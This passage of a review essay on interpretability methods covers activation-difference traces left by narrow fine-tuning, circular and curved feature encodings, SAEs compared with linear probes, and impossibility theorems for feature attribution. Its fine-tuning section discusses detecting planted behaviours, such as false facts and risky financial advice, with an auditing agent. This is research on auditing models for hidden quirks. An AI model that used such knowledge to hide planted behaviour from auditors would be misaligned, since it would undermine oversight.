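This experiment compares ways of planting a quirk, not attribution methods. None of the four techniques scores how much each input or unit contributed to an output, so the experiment can't show whether gradients would still beat ablation on a distilled model. But it shows that two models can behave alike and differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret. A benchmark that uses only one training method can't show how much of a tool's success depends on that method.

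### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a more specific reason why planted behaviours can be easy to detect. They studied 33 language models that had been fine-tuned, some by them and some by other researchers, on narrow topics such as false facts, risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts, then averaged the difference in activations across the texts at each of the first five tokens.

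These average differences revealed the training topic even though the text was unrelated to it. When the team added the difference to the activations of the model trained on financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote a pitch for high-growth stocks.

The team then gave the differences to a GPT-5 agent, which could also ask the models five questions. The agent identified the broad topic for 91% of the fine-tuned models. Without the differences, even an agent that could ask 50 questions identified the topic for only 39%.

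The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a network can reduce its error by shifting its activations towards baking on every input. To test this, the team took the component of each activation along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's value. This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training documents. Two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary web text, as overfitting would imply.

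The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also removed most of the trace, and the agent generally failed when the two were mixed in equal amounts. However, Szablewski and colleagues found that this did not work reliably. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, adding the same proportion of unrelated data lowered the activation oracle's accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

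The disagreement may come partly from how strongly the models learned the behaviour. In the earlier study, adding unrelated data also made the models, especially Llama, learn the false facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted their training to keep the behaviour equally frequent, so weaker behaviour cannot explain any drop in readability.

A constant push is a bigger problem for some benchmarks than others. It can show that a model's training was about cars, but since it is the same for every input, it can't by itself show that the model decides by fuel economy. *Pando* gives its agent the topic and tests whether it can find the rule, so the push should help the agent little. Narrow training could still make the rule's own features unusually prominent.

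Both studies cast more doubt on claims that a tool works than on claims that it fails. Planting a behaviour can leave signals that a naturally learned one would probably lack, and a successful tool may depend on them. A tool that fails even with those signals available is unlikely to do better without them.

The best results also generally required comparing the model with the original. A researcher who plants a quirk always has the original model, but someone studying a behaviour that emerged during a model's main training may have no suitable earlier version.

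This argument applies to behaviours that training makes easy to find, but not to features that designers deliberately make hard to find, as they may have done with the country feature in the BlueDot network. A linear probe's failure on that feature matters in practice only if ordinary models use similar encodings.

### Circles and curves in language models

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the best-known natural candidates, features for days and months. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, patching only the plane that contains the circle had most of the effect of patching the whole layer.

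A linear probe can work well on a feature encoded as a circle. Suppose a layer places the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. A readout along Tuesday's direction gives 1 on Tuesday, cos(360°/7) ≈ 0.62 on Monday and Wednesday, and less on the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Tuesday from the rest. As with the time-of-day example, the circle is a problem only for methods designed for one direction per feature.

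The geometry alone also can't prove that the network represents the week as one circular feature. Seven separate features compressed into two dimensions could form the same shape, much as five features formed a pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' small networks. Shi and colleagues describe a study that produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

A clean circle also does not show that the network uses it well. GPT-2 Small has clear circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months correctly. Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right.

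Newer studies have found more complicated curves. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied a language model on a task that involves counting characters. The model represented the count along a curve in a few dimensions and manipulated that curve to do the task. Each SAE latent covered only part of the curve.

Bhalla and colleagues (2026) examined several curved features in Llama-3.1-8B with five SAE designs. The reconstruction of a curve kept improving as latents were added, long after they outnumbered the dimensions the curve occupies, so the SAEs did not represent the curves compactly with a few latents. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents for the final digit and others for the decade.

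The team also tried to identify which latents belong to the same feature. A fair score for curved features would require this grouping. Comparing the latents' directions did not separate the groups for colours, days and temperatures, but comparing which latents were active together did. A benchmark with planted curves could test whether the second method is reliable.

### Codes based on size, and products made linear

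Encodings based on magnitude can also arise through training. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a list of tokens. The networks learned to distinguish positions in the list by the scale of the stored values instead of giving each position its own direction. The number 735 is loosely similar, since it stores three digits at three scales. No weighted sum isolates the middle digit, because the result would have to change between 735 and 745 but stay the same between 745 and 845.

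This shows that ordinary training can produce such a code without anyone setting the weights or penalising linear encodings. But the networks were small and learned a single artificial task, so they are weak evidence about large language models.

Language models can also make an apparently difficult feature easy to read. In informal tests on LLaMA-2-13B, each sentence started with "Alice" or "Bob", and some contained "not". Linear probes could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence met exactly one of two conditions (the XOR rule): it started with "Alice", or it contained "not". If the layer had stored only the two separate conditions, a linear probe could have been right at most 75% of the time.

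The model must therefore have had another direction that separates the XOR cases, although the combination has no obvious use. The probe no longer beat 75% after the model's weights were shuffled, so having many dimensions doesn't by itself explain the direction.

The product rule can thus be nonlinear in the inputs but linear in the activations. A method that scores words one at a time could still miss the interaction, while a probe on the right layer would find it. A probe's success wouldn't show that the model uses the feature, however.

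Extra directions like these could also make a probe for an ordinary feature fail on new data. Suppose a layer stores *a*, *b* and their XOR along separate directions of equal strength, and a researcher trains a probe for *a* on data where *b* is always false. The XOR is then identical to *a*, so the probe relies on both directions equally. On data where *b* is always true, the XOR is the opposite of *a*, so the two contributions cancel and the probe does no better than chance. Real probes often transfer better than this, perhaps because the XOR directions are weaker.

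### How common are the difficult encodings?

Distributed encodings seem to be common in ordinary models. Shi and colleagues describe a study of how Pythia-70M, a small language model, matches verbs to their subjects. About 100 SAE latents accounted for most of the model's behaviour on the task, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Scoring neurons one at a time would make each look minor, as in the example with 100 units.

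There is also some evidence that superposition creates false connections in real models. Olah and colleagues compared the weights in their toy models with those of a one-layer language model and found similar distributions. For one feature of the language model, the intended and false connections overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. The team describes these findings as low-confidence.

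The known nonlinear and curved encodings are mostly individual examples: days, months, years, character counts, colours and temperatures, each found in one or a few models. We can't estimate from these how many of a model's features are encoded this way. The search methods also affect which encodings are found, because a linear probe can find only what a weighted sum reveals, and researchers usually look for circles in concepts they already know to be cyclical.

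*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that information about a concept can survive in the squares and products of activations after researchers remove it linearly. Because this happened after an intervention, it isn't evidence about untouched models.

The part of a model's activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct might seem to give an upper limit. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance as

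0.186 + 2.708 · d^(−0.317),

where d is the number of latents. By this formula, an SAE with 16,384 latents would leave about 31% unexplained, and one with a million latents would leave 22%. Even an unlimited number would leave 18.6%, although that figure is an extrapolation.

This remainder doesn't measure nonlinear features, because some of it comes from imperfect training and some may come from features that are active too often for a sparse description. A curved feature may also leave no remainder if enough latents each cover part of it.

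A component's share of the variance is also a poor guide to its effect on the output. In another study by Gurnee and colleagues, swapping a component that held only 6–7% of the variance of a concept's vector put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping everything else did so in only 5%. A nonlinear encoding could therefore make up little of the activation and still have a large effect on the output.

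### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even for a familiar encoding, an attribution may not answer a user's question. For example, someone whose loan application was rejected may want to know whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that many popular methods can't answer such questions reliably.

The theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output at x and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of functions that each take a single input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

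The user wants to know how the output changes when feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value. The theorem requires two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways the user wants to tell apart inside the neighbourhood, and follow simple piecewise linear functions outside it.

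ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition because they can represent such functions. Linear models don't meet it, which is why attributions can work well on them.

Two functions of one input show why the conclusion follows. Let the baseline be 0, x = 1 and δ = 0.2. The first function falls in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to −0.2 at 0.8, then rises with a slope of 1. The second is its mirror image, rising to 0.2 and then falling with a slope of −1. Both are 0 at the baseline and at x = 1, so every complete method gives the input a score of zero in both cases. Yet increasing the input from 1 raises the output of the first function and lowers the output of the second.

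The score can also change when the function near x = 1 does not. If the first function started at −5 instead of 0, the score would be 5. Linearity extends the example to models with many inputs, because the function of x can be one term in a sum. Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that any local behaviour can occur with any score.

Now suppose a user applies some test to the scores to decide between two possible behaviours. Let sensitivity and specificity be the test's worst-case chances of being right under each behaviour. The theorem states that

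sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A coin flip reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. No rule based only on these scores can guarantee a better result across all the allowed models.

The gradient does answer the question in the example, because it is 1 for the first function and −1 for the second. It can always do so for a small enough change, though how small depends on the function. The other methods have the problem because completeness ties their scores to the output at a baseline that may be far away.

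### Wrong answers on average, and on real data

A worst-case result could depend on strange functions that training never produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1, complete and linear methods give a score with the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

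The printed result seems to also require that the baseline average zero. With n = 2, a baseline with mean 0 and mean square 0.7 gives the wrong sign about 31% of the time. A baseline fixed at 0.8 also meets the printed condition, since 0.8² = 0.64, but it gives the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot even in this simple family.

The team also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. These datasets had no planted features, but the team could still find the correct answers to local questions by changing an input and running the network again. They moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether the attributions showed both which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

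On both questions, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but all five methods were close to guessing on images. This is direct evidence that these methods can fail on ordinary trained networks.

The theorem doesn't imply that the scores are wrong about what they measure. In the example, zero is the correct value for how much the output changes between the baseline and x. The theorem also doesn't rule out better results for a restricted class of models, for a user who combines attributions with other evidence, or for methods that aren't complete and linear. For a specific local question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can be slow but measures the answer directly.

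The theorem also helps explain why success on planted features may not transfer. A benchmark with three or four known formulas tests a method on only a few of the functions a network could learn. The method can find the right inputs for every formula and still mislead users about other functions.

### Do the rankings agree?

A direct check would be to score the same methods on planted and ordinary models and correlate the two rankings. The circuit tests by Mueller and colleagues make this possible for one planted transformer. The ranking of methods on that transformer had a correlation of 0.65 with the ranking on Qwen, but about zero with the ranking on GPT-2.

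Even the higher figure is only borderline evidence of agreement, because two random rankings of ten methods would have a correlation of at least 0.65, positive or negative, about 5% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 would need about 16 methods to meet the same standard. The GPT-2 and Qwen rankings also agreed only partly with each other, so there may be no single ranking that holds everywhere.

*XAI-Units* allows a more limited test, of whether results from handcrafted networks carry over to networks trained on the same rules. The table gives the rank correlation between the two kinds of network for the paper's seven methods, calculated from the published errors.

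| Rule | Rank correlation | Worst method in both networks |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.83 | KernelSHAP |
| Conflict | 0.52 | KernelSHAP |
| Interaction | 0.48 | KernelSHAP |
| Pertinent negative | 0.27 | Gradient times input |

The worst method was the same in both networks for all four rules. The top of the ranking was less stable, and on interactions gradient times input fell from joint first to sixth out of seven. This fits the idea that failures carry over better than successes. However, KernelSHAP probably did badly in both networks because it used too few samples, not because of the encoding.

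For SAEs, the evidence that results carry over to real models is mixed. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark of over 200 SAEs on two language models. In its main comparison, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of eight scores, though their reconstruction was average. This resembles how these SAEs did on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's planted features, but conflicts with Korznikov and colleagues' tests, where Matryoshka SAEs came last. Some of the real-model benchmark's scores also don't reliably measure feature recovery.

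The most consistent ranking puts linear probes above SAEs. Probes read planted directions more accurately than even the best SAEs did. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with transformers trained on records of chess games. Nobody planted features in these models, but the correct answers are known because the rules of chess determine the board position after every move.

In that test, linear probes scored 0.98 both for classifying properties of the board and for reconstructing it, while the best SAEs scored 0.48 and 0.85. SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights scored only 0.11 and 0.01, so the ordinary SAEs had found real information about the game.

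The planted benchmarks ranked probes above SAEs for detecting a concept that a researcher can name and label, and the same ranking held in language models. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression probes when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data. The SAE classifiers won on some datasets but did worse on average in all four settings. These results don't show that probes can replace SAEs when the researcher doesn't know which concepts to look for.
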